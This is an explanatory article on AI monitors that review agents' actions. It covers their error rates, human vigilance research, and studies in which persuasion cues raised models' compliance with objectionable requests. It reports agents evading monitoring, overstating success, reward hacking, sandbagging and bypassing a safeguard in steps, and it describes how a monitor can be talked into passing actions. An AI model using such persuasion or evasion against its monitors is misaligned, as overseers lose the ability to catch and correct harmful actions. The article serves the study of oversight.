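# Whether AI monitors resist manipulation by the systems they oversee, and how they inherit bias from training

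## What an AI monitor is and how its errors are measured

An AI monitor is a model that reviews another AI system's actions or outputs and flags those that look harmful or forbidden. The monitored system is usually an agent, meaning a language model that runs commands, edits files or browses the web on someone's behalf. Developers now use monitors in place of people to approve an agent's steps as it works or to read the record afterwards.

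Writers disagree about whether AI monitors can soundly replace human inspectors, who get tired and give way to charm and threats. Some hold that a machine reviewer has none of these weaknesses. Others answer that a model trained on human writing picks up human susceptibilities and prejudices, or that a reviewer's independence depends on its circumstances, such as who chooses it and what it gets to read, and little on whether it is a human or a machine. Testing any of these views requires knowing what a monitor does with a case and how to count its mistakes.

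### What a monitor reads and returns

A language model bases its decisions on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. A monitor's context contains its instructions and as much of the monitored system's record as its designers choose to include. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from the AI developer OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions and final answer with monitors that saw only its chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they act. The monitors that saw only actions and final answers had middling results, and those that saw only the chain of thought did clearly better. Monitors that saw everything, which is OpenAI's usual practice, did best.

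Giving a monitor more text does not always make it more accurate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to approve its commands, and removed the results of those commands because they can contain hostile instructions. Putting both back made the monitor worse at catching commands that went beyond what the user had allowed. A version that saw only the commands missed fewer of these than either of the others, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

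The two results probably differ because the tasks do. Guan and colleagues often wanted to know how a model had reached its answer, and its written reasoning is the natural evidence for that, while Anthropic's monitor has to decide whether a user consented to a particular command. Developers may also lose written reasoning as a source of evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies, warned that it may be fragile, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening.

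A monitor outputs a verdict, which is its decision on the case. In Claude Code, a fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a one-word verdict, yes or no. If the answer is to block, a second stage rereads the same text and reasons at length before deciding. Other monitors return more detail. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model Claude assesses each of its own conversations. It reports whether the request looks harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether it refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

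The consequences of a verdict also vary. When an agent in Claude Code is blocked, it gets the reason and tries another route, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false. After an agent bypassed a safeguard through steps that each looked acceptable alone, OpenAI had that monitor review entire sessions. Other monitoring is offline, which means it reviews actions after they have run. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual form, in which monitors read transcripts of agents working inside a company and human reviewers look at whatever the monitors flag.

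Much of the evidence about monitors comes from research on two similar kinds of model, LLM judges and reward models. An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade or compare answers, for instance to score a benchmark. A reward model is trained to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models, so its errors can affect everything those models learn to do. A monitor's error has a narrower effect, because it lets through one harmful action or blocks one harmless one. Findings about judges apply reasonably well to monitors when the same general-purpose model does both jobs under written instructions. They apply less well when the judge only picks the better of two answers, because it doesn't have to decide how much suspicion is enough to raise an alarm.

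### How developers build monitors, and why they use them now

A monitor begins as a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human-written text. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and give acceptable answers, using human ratings, a reward model, or the outputs of a "teacher" model for it to imitate. Some developers also train it on cases labelled harmful or harmless, but often they just give a general-purpose model written instructions. The Claude Code monitor, for example, ran on Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary Anthropic model, with a fixed template. The template contains instructions to judge a command by its real effect and to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It is filled in with a description of what the user trusts, more than twenty default rules about what to block,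 and some exceptions.

The choice of underlying general model may matter less than one would expect. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as monitors and found no significant difference in average performance. The models could still make different mistakes on individual cases.

The plainest reason for using monitors is volume. When the evaluation organisation METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents, known as the Hugging Face incident, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, often millions of words or word-pieces long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help, as Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

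People also approve too readily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company then had 1,053 paid testers complete a coding session in which the agent asked to run one clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be smaller in real work, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in a mock environment. In August 2026, the company made the monitor the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It is also the default for Anthropic's own staff.

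OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitors for every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which its stronger models use tools. The company says monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors are the main oversight of agents deployed inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. In the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model monitors itself. This takes little extra computing power because the model has already processed the conversation, but any blind spot in its conduct could also be a blind spot in its review.

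### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, so a miss rate of 10% means a hit rate of 90%. Judging a monitor requires both error rates, because a monitor that flags every case has a miss rate of 0% but a false alarm rate of 100%.

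What links them is the threshold, how much suspicion a monitor needs before it flags a case. Raise it and false alarms fall while misses climb. The question of how well the monitor tells harmful from harmless cases, wherever it sets its threshold, is a separate one, and the name for that ability is sensitivity. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives it a number:

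d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the monitor gives every case a suspicion score. The scores of harmless cases form one bell curve, and the scores of harmful cases form another of the same width further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The threshold is a cutoff score somewhere on that scale.

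A monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases with a 1% false alarm rate has a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless peak and 1.28 below the harmful one, so d′, the distance between the peaks, is about 3.6. If the monitor only becomes more lenient, raising its threshold by half a standard deviation, the hit rate drops to 78% and the false alarm rate to 0.24%, but d′ is still about 3.6. If something confuses the monitor instead, its hit rate might also drop to 78% while its false alarm rate stays at 1%, which lowers d′ to 3.1. Resetting the threshold can undo the leniency but not the confusion, because the two peaks have moved closer together.

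Language models show this separation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studied how models decide whether a situation calls for action ("criterion" is the theory's word for threshold). A targeted change to the weights of four models shifted the threshold with no significant change in sensitivity, while ordinary training on labelled examples changed both. Using the formula doesn't require assumptions about what happens inside the model. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), for example, uses the theory only to break performance into components.

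The first stage of the Claude Code monitor alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. Adding the second stage, which reasons more slowly, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, for a d′ of about 3.6. The higher d′ means that the second stage made the monitor better at telling harmful actions from ordinary ones, as well as more lenient. Raising the first stage's threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4% would have increased the miss rate to about 41%. These figures are rough, since the false alarm rates come from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and the miss rates from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

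A monitor's miss rate also depends on the cases used to test it. The same two-stage monitor that missed 17% of the real oversteps missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A later version missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and 7% of attacks written by an outside firm to defeat it. It is also not always clear who decided what was harmful. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger monitor flagged, with 1% false alarms, but the 78% measures agreement between two models and doesn't account for harm that both missed.

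### When harmful cases are rare

When harmful cases are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 cases in 10,000 are harmful. A monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 9 of them but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless cases, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false.

| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | True alarms in 10,000 cases | False alarms in 10,000 cases |
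|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 9 | 100 |
| More lenient | 78% | 0.24% | 3.6 | 8 | 24 |
| Confused | 78% | 1% | 3.1 | 8 | 100 |

The lenient monitor misses about one more real case but sends reviewers 76 fewer false alarms, which many companies would consider worthwhile. The confused monitor misses the same additional case without reducing false alarms.

Guan and colleagues consider a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases. As harmful cases become rarer, the share of its alarms that are correct falls sharply. They therefore score monitors by multiplying the share of harmful cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. This score does not depend on how common harm is, but it does depend on the monitor's threshold. The original monitor in the table would score 0.89 and the lenient one 0.78, although they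 are equally good at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

How rare harm is in practice depends on the kind of harm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%, and severe overstatement of success in about as many. At that frequency, most of the original monitor's alarms would be true. The most serious incidents appear to be far rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access left 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew of and no others as serious. A reviewer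 with a 1% false alarm rate would have flagged about 92,000 harmless transcripts for people to check.

Hall and Thompson reach a similar conclusion from tests on agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). They consider such monitors very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet feasible for uses that require catching nearly every instance.

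Developers respond by stacking monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes that read the monitored model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation, and finally human review. Each layer receives fewer cases than the one before, so it can examine each case more closely. But every automated layer has to flag a harmful case before a person sees it, so if any layer misses the case, no later layer will catch it.

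### Five ways a verdict could go wrong

Whether an AI monitor can be manipulated is too broad a question to test, but it can be divided into narrower ones. One is whether charm works, meaning that a friendly manner or a plausible excuse from the monitored system leads the monitor to pass an action it would otherwise flag. If excuses come mainly with harmful actions, they make harmful cases look more like harmless ones, and d′ falls. Intimidation uses threats or warnings of consequences to make flagging seem riskier, which most likely raises the monitor's threshold for flagging. A test for fatigue compares how the monitor judges the same action early and late in a long transcript.

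A monitor shows favouritism when its judgement of an action depends on who took it. It may judge its own work, or that of similar models, more leniently. In self-attribution bias, a model is more lenient towards an action when the action appears as its own earlier turn.

Inherited bias is a systematic slant in a monitor's verdicts that comes from its base model, its teacher model or the human labels in its training, and it can occur without any manipulation. Overall error rates can hide it completely. For example, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate might wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless cases from nine-tenths of its users and 5.5% of those from the remaining tenth.

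## The case that automated observers escape human weaknesses

The case for AI monitors begins with the fact that people perform poorly when watching for rare events. Psychologists have studied this weakness since the 1940s, and their results give a baseline for judging how much better a machine could do.

### How human watchfulness declines

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer step around a clock face and reported occasional double steps. They caught fewer of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes it as almost ubiquitous in long watches. In early results from three laboratories, with watches of up to two hours and about 30 signals an hour, one group's detection rate fell from about 85% to about 75%,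 and the other two groups' rates fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback reduced or removed the decline in performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. People apparently cannot stay alert just by deciding to, which is one reason to want an automated observer that doesn't rely on effort to stay attentive.

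Psychologists dispute whether observers who catch fewer signals as a watch goes on have lost sensitivity or only raised their threshold for reporting one. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a higher threshold and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity, measured as d′, fell during the watch. John Swets concluded in a 1977 review that a stricter threshold almost always explained part of the decline and frequently all of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

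Whether observers lose sensitivity or only raise their threshold for reporting a signal seems to depend on the task. In a 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, listeners lost sensitivity only when sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and they had to compare each one with their memory of the last to notice a slightly louder tone. When the signal was a tone inside a burst of noise, or when the sounds came half as fast, only the threshold rose. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, averaging 0.73 standard deviations.

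Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses are artefacts. In an easy task, observers make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so the formula for d′ shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. The team asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures and included some words for creatures without four legs. On that harder comparison, the threshold rose and sensitivity held steady. More recent work adds a third possible cause, lapses, when the observer isn't attending at all. McCarley and Yamani found evidence in 2021 for all three causes, but when another team applied their method to a large earlier dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some measured losses are artefacts but argues that rejecting them all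 is unwarranted.

Tiredness may not explain all of the decline. Craig analysed 30 studies in 1978 and argued that people begin a watch expecting too many signals, then learn how rare they are and report fewer. A monitor that judges each case with no record of earlier ones cannot adjust in this way. Not every animal shows the decline, either. Jumping spiders' detection rate fell from 57% to 40% within about twelve minutes, but dolphins kept detecting a target tone for at least 120 hours, probably because half of a dolphin's brain can sleep at a time. The decline therefore depends on how the observer works, and an observer built differently might not show it.

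Researchers have applied these findings to AI oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a signal detection task, in which overseers must notice signs of trouble and interpret them correctly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers fatigue physiologically inevitable and proposes rotating people between tasks and sharing long-running work among several overseers. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), people who check a language model's labels drift into passive agreement as the work becomes tiring and repetitive. Trust makes the problem worse, since supervisors who over-trust automation may accept decisions that clearly contradict common sense, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

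Over-trust may well be a bigger problem than fatigue. The declines in early laboratory studies were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, far too small to explain why Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. If people miss danger mainly because they assume the agent is right, rest breaks won't help much, and the case for a machine reviewer doesn't depend on fatigue alone.

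### Why a machine might do better

Etzioni and Etzioni argued in *Keeping AI Legal* that auditors, inspectors and police cannot ensure on their own that AI systems obey the law, and need AI oversight programs to help them. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025), an article for people in government, says that AI, unlike a human auditor, "doesn't get tired or overlook details". Managers who took part in the research for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) expected AI agents to avoid mistakes caused by personal preference, fatigue or bias, though one said only that people imagine a system to be less prone to such flaws.

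These claims concern capacity, fatigue and bias. The full view, that machines also resist charm and intimidation, requires further arguments.

The simplest argument is that an AI monitor has no money, career or body, so it can't be bribed or threatened the way a human inspector can. A company under inspection can offer an inspector money or a better job, or threaten the inspector's career or safety.

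People can also be persuaded by argument alone. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about confining a superintelligent system that only answers questions, describes how such a system could guess each human gatekeeper's weaknesses and exploit rivalries between them. The paper cites games in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He succeeded in three of five games, although the gatekeepers stood to gain $10 by refusing. Five games for small stakes are weak evidence about professional inspectors, but they show that a person can know exactly what the other side wants and still agree to it.

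The same paper also suggests that if AIs turn out to suffer from fatigue or falling motivation as people do, operators can save a copy of a monitor at its peak and reload it whenever its performance starts to decline. This is a better argument than denying that machines tire, since it works even if they do. But operators would have to measure the monitor's performance to know when it is at its best and when it has begun to decline.

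Reloading would also prevent a monitored system from building a relationship with its monitor over time. A human inspector who visits the same plant for years may become friends with its managers, while a monitor that starts every case from the same state has no history with anyone. However, reloading also erases the monitor's earlier suspicions. A monitor that reads a whole session, as OpenAI's does, retains suspicions from earlier in that session, but it is no longer in a fresh state by the end. Reloading between sessions does not prevent a decline during a session.

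A developer that has one good monitor can run thousands of copies of it, whereas a company that wants thousands of human inspectors has to hire and train each of them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) presents monitoring agents as a way to contend with the superhuman scale and speed of other agents, but describes them as susceptible to the same risks. If their presence leads people to rely on AI agents more, a failure could also do wider and longer-lasting damage. A trick that works on one monitor will probably work on every copy of it, while one that works on a human inspector may fail on the next.

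A single model might also apply one standard to every case. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis from Eindhoven, supports using LLM judges partly because they apply the same criteria across thousands of evaluations, without human raters' fatigue or disagreements. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites work in which automated judges produced a more stable consensus than individual human raters, but states that the judges must be validated against physicians. The evidence for consistency is mixed, however. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) collects studies in which LLM judges scored the same qualities inconsistently or favoured an answer because of its position in the list.

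A monitor can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test of two AI verifiers on 30 files of evidence about work on computer networks. Six files were clean and 24 had one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw device output. Each verifier judged every file three times, without being told which were defective. Both accepted all 30 files, including the 24 defective ones. A simple rule-based checker accepted the clean files and rejected all the defective ones, though the researchers had written it specifically for the four kinds of defect in the test. The verifiers ran on smaller models, and stronger ones might have done better. Still, anyone who tested only the verifiers' consistency would have rated them highly.

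An AI inspector might keep secrets better than a person. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how countries could check that organisations are not doing research banned by an international agreement. An AI could screen code, experiment logs and documents, and pass on only findings relevant to compliance, so that human inspectors never see proprietary details. The proposal depends on the reviewing AIs being competent, not trying to sabotage the verification, and resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Inspectors would still have to check that the AIs meet these conditions.

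### Can one AI keep up with another?

Speed is the advantage that writers have developed furthest in theory, mostly in response to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. Monitoring here means predicting a system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before they appear. For a system A, the paper defines it as a function:

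M(A): I → P(U)

I is the set of inputs the system might receive, U is the set of advanced capabilities it might show, and P(U) is the set of all combinations of those capabilities. For every input, the monitor has to identify the right combination. Ten possible capabilities already give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

Defenders of AI-to-AI monitoring accept Yampolskiy's arguments but ask how many of them depend on the monitor being human. They sort the arguments into three tiers:

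- **Arguments that disappear.** Roughly a third rest on human limits, such as slow reactions, short lives and limited comprehension. An AI monitor can run at a speed comparable to that of the system it watches.
- **Arguments that weaken.** People cannot choose how far an AI's abilities exceed their own, but a developer can choose how far apart two AIs are. An AI monitor may also be able to decode part of another model's opaque inner workings, and it can watch far more systems.
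- **Arguments that hold for any monitor.** Some abilities emerge without warning. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. An AI may make a "treacherous turn", cooperating until it has enough power to defect. A model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that no efficient test can find in advance.

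The defenders expect AI monitors to improve the ability to cope by orders of magnitude, even for the last tier, because a monitor could detect changed behaviour in milliseconds, while people might need days or months.

The point about reaction time is sound, but the one about comprehension is weaker because an AI monitor may not understand a more capable AI. No measurement supports the "orders of magnitude" claim. A fast response also helps only if the monitor recognises the behaviour as harmful, and slowness was not why the verifiers accepted every defective file.

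The defenders also argue that deceiving a person only requires exploiting cognitive biases, whereas deceiving an AI monitor requires continuously falsifying whole statistical patterns. This is plausible for a narrow program that tracks, say, the volume of network traffic, but much less so for a language model that reads an agent's record, because one false explanation may be enough to deceive it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) notes that a false explanation cannot mislead a rule engine that compares fields in payment records, but such an engine also cannot check a message or a contract clause, whereas AI monitors can apply judgement to every action but "are the ones that can be persuaded".

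Yamakawa, whose ideas appear in *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, calls for an "AI immune system", a decentralised network that would detect harmful AI activity and quickly isolate it or shut it down. Many AIs would watch one another, so no single monitor would have to be smarter than the agents around it. The hope is that each additional monitor multiplies the difficulty of deceiving the network.

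Several monitors can miss fewer harmful cases than one if they make their mistakes independently. If each of n monitors misses a share m of harmful cases and a single flag is enough to stop an action, all of them miss a share mⁿ. Three monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%. But if each also has a 1% false alarm rate, the three would wrongly stop about 3% of harmless actions. Requiring two flags out of three would cut false alarms to about 0.03% and miss 2.8% of harmful cases, both lower than for a single monitor.

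If the three are copies of one model reading the same text, however, they may all miss the same 10%, and adding more copies would not help. Copying a model is the easiest way to get many monitors, but the least likely to make them independent. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an earlier version of the idea that takes this into account, in which operators put the same question to several AIs that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. The AIs must be quite different, and preferably not know one another's motives. The paper still rates such checks as probably too uncertain to rely on.

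Yampolskiy writes that the paper's conclusion holds "even if an AI Monitor is not human". A narrow AI may lack the breadth to assess a general one, and if two agents run at very different speeds, neither can usefully monitor the other. A monitor clever enough to understand an advanced system might escape human control or manipulate the system it watches, and the two might enter an arms race. Yampolskiy lists mutual monitoring among AIs as a way to reduce some of the risk, but not as a solution.

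The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are discussing different tasks. Yampolskiy argues that it is impossible to predict what a system will become able to do. The monitors that developers use today judge actions that an agent has proposed or already taken, and such a monitor might catch an agent deleting a customer's files even if it could predict nothing. The objection about monitor strength is harder to answer, since a weak monitor may fail to interpret what it observes and a strong one needs a monitor of its own. A network of modest monitors solves this problem only if weak models can recognise harm in a stronger model's actions, which theory alone cannot establish.

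### What a machine's nature settles

Every AI monitor has some advantages over a human one, however good or bad its judgement. It has no salary that someone could cut and no body that someone could hurt, and its operators can reload the same saved state as often as they like. However, the people who run it are still open to financial pressure.

An AI monitor has no job to lose, but a threat still becomes part of its context, and the monitor may give a different verdict when the record contains a warning about lawsuits. Similarly, a model without feelings could still become more lenient towards a polite agent if politeness in its context makes a "pass" more likely. Testing for these effects requires giving the monitor pairs of cases that differ only in the threat or the praise and comparing its errors.

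Roy's thesis assumes that LLM judges avoid fatigue and reports no test of this, but it does test whether models resist persuasion. In a large experiment, nine models each played a series of characters and answered five differently worded questions about statements from propaganda tweets, before and after reading another model's argument. Roy measured how far the answers moved with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they separate. Some models' answers barely moved, while others' moved a great deal. Because the models were playing characters, part of the movement may reflect the role, and the same models might be steadier as judges. Roy nevertheless chose the most resistant models for the judging panel rather than assuming that any model would resist persuasion.

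## The case that models trained on human text respond to persuasion as people do

Even a model without feelings can learn how people with feelings behave. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people who trust experts, return favours and make exceptions for friends. Those who doubt that AI monitors resist persuasion argue that a model learns these habits from its training, just as it learns grammar.

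### How a model could learn to give way

Suppose that people in a model's training text agree to a certain kind of request 30% of the time when a stranger makes it and 50% of the time when an expert does. To predict the text well, the model has to learn the difference:

P(agreement | request, expert) > P(agreement | request, stranger)

When the model later receives a request itself, it may reproduce the same pattern, whether or not it respects experts.

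Later training with human raters could strengthen models' tendency to respond to persuasion. Raters prefer polite and cooperative answers, so they may inadvertently reward a model for responding to social pressure, as Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, suggest in *Call Me A Jerk*. The paper describes models as "parahuman", meaning that they behave as if they had human motives, such as wanting to fit in, although they have no human biology or experience.

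If this account is right, models from rival companies should share the weakness, because they learn from similar text. Cues that rarely precede agreement in human writing should have little effect on them. A monitor would be susceptible too, since it starts from the same kind of base model.

### The Wharton experiments

Both Wharton studies tested seven principles of persuasion set out by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team. The 2025 study asked one small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left out or neutralised the persuasive cue. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and prompt type, and used a language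 model to judge whether each answer complied. The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

In this experiment, compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the control prompt, so incidental wording could matter as much as persuasion. When Meincke and colleagues tried other insults and drugs, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. They now call the study preliminary.

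Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making a regulated substance. The researchers chose six substances from official US lists, each from a different pharmacological category, and used only ones that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total.

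Newer models often give a partial answer, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no score with three levels: refusal, partial compliance that withheld key details, and full compliance. A language model again scored the responses, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. With partial answers counted as compliance, the models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

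| Principle | What the cue appeals to | 2025, control | 2025, persuasion | 2026, control | 2026, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 18% | 84% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier, smaller agreement | 10% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 64% | 75% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 49% | 57% | 24% | 31% |
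| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 31% | 81% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others do | 46% | 57% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | Shared identity | 16% | 50% | 23% | 45% |

The 2025 columns average the two requests. In the 2026 study, each principle increased compliance in all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment had by far the largest effect, and without it the average increase would have been about 12 points instead of 16. Liking, the principle closest to ordinary charm, added only 7 points.

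These figures do not reliably rank the principles, because each depends on how the researchers worded the principle. Authority added 66 points in 2025 but only 10 in 2026. Results for individual combinations also varied widely. The business school's publication Knowledge at Wharton reports that a cue of shared identity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% in a test with one substance.

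### Why the effect shrank

The 2026 effect was less than half the size of the 2025 one. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's smaller model, which did not reason before answering, and to its easier request for an insult. But the researchers also changed the prompts and the scoring, so it is unclear from the two headline figures how much of the drop came from better models.

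In a 2025 pilot, the team repeated its first experiment with GPT-4o, a larger model of the same generation as GPT-4o mini, which better isolates the effect of the model. In 22 of 49 combinations of request and principle, GPT-4o either always complied with the control prompt or never complied with either prompt. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The effect was only 10 points, compared with 39 in the original experiment, even though GPT-4o had no reasoning step. Much of the original effect was probably specific to a small model.

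Reasoning may therefore explain less of the improvement than it seems to. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compared high and medium reasoning effort across ten topics and found that a question's framing swayed models about equally in both settings. But it did not compare reasoning with no reasoning, and the Wharton team found that reasoning helped in some conversations. The models sometimes recognised a persuasion tactic and named it in their written reasoning.

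Two of the researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that models' compliance falls sharply when they detect a tactic. The team had to make its cues subtler for the newer models. The 16-point effect therefore reflects both stronger resistance and more careful persuasion, and the cruder cues used in 2025 might have had much less effect on these models. A capable monitored system could make its own cues subtler in the same way.

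Newer models are not firmer in every respect, either. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would agree to write persuasive messages for harmful causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never did, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. Writing propaganda is different from being persuaded, but the result shows that safety training can improve at one company and get worse at another.

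### How closely models resemble people

The Wharton researchers told Dolan that models became more likely to do something when a prompt cited a survey of people who recommended it, but that citing a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits the parahuman account, since models learn from human writing, in which people often follow other people and almost never follow the opinions of AIs. The interview gives no figures for this comparison, so the evidence is only suggestive.

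Another well-known technique, door-in-the-face, apparently works much better on people than on models. Someone makes a large request, accepts a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In Cialdini's original 1975 field experiment, this raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Wharton team did not test it, and cites research in which strategies based on retreating to a smaller request were among the weakest against models.

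A simpler mechanism could explain both this weakness and the strength of commitment. A model's earlier answers are part of its context, and it tends to continue the pattern there, so it is more likely to agree if it has just agreed to something similar and to refuse if it has just refused. People who give in after the asker retreats to a smaller request seem to feel that they owe a concession in return. Even if a model doesn't reproduce that feeling, it might still be easy to lead from one agreement to the next.

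Models can also be more susceptible to persuasion than people are. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects in their 2025 study were about ten times as large as those in typical social science experiments. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes an experiment in which fourteen models played a decision game designed for people. Players paid to uncover hidden prize values before choosing a basket, and misleading nudges swayed the models more than they swayed humans.

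The effect of status is smaller but consistent. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs of characters of unequal rank, such as a manager and an employee. Persuasion attempts by the higher-ranking character succeeded more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points depending on the model. Characters also complied slightly more often with harmful requests from their superiors. Some of this may be role-play, since a model playing an employee convincingly would defer to the manager.

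Vijjini and colleagues also looked at when in training these effects appear. They compared models trained to imitate example answers with models that had then learned from preferences between answers, and found little difference. They conclude that deference to status comes mainly from the initial training on text and from the conversation itself. But both groups had already been trained on example answers, so the comparison shows only that learning from preferences adds little. Testing base models, which have had only the initial training, would show more directly whether the text is responsible.

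Models might also inherit resistance to persuasion. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested eight models on moral questions and found that they did not simply defer to others. Stronger models abandoned their positions much less often than weaker ones, even when everyone else disagreed with them. But the models tended to reject views far from their own whether or not those views were correct, and the paper calls their resistance "inherited rather than rational". A monitor that resists persuasion in this way could also fail to respond to good evidence.

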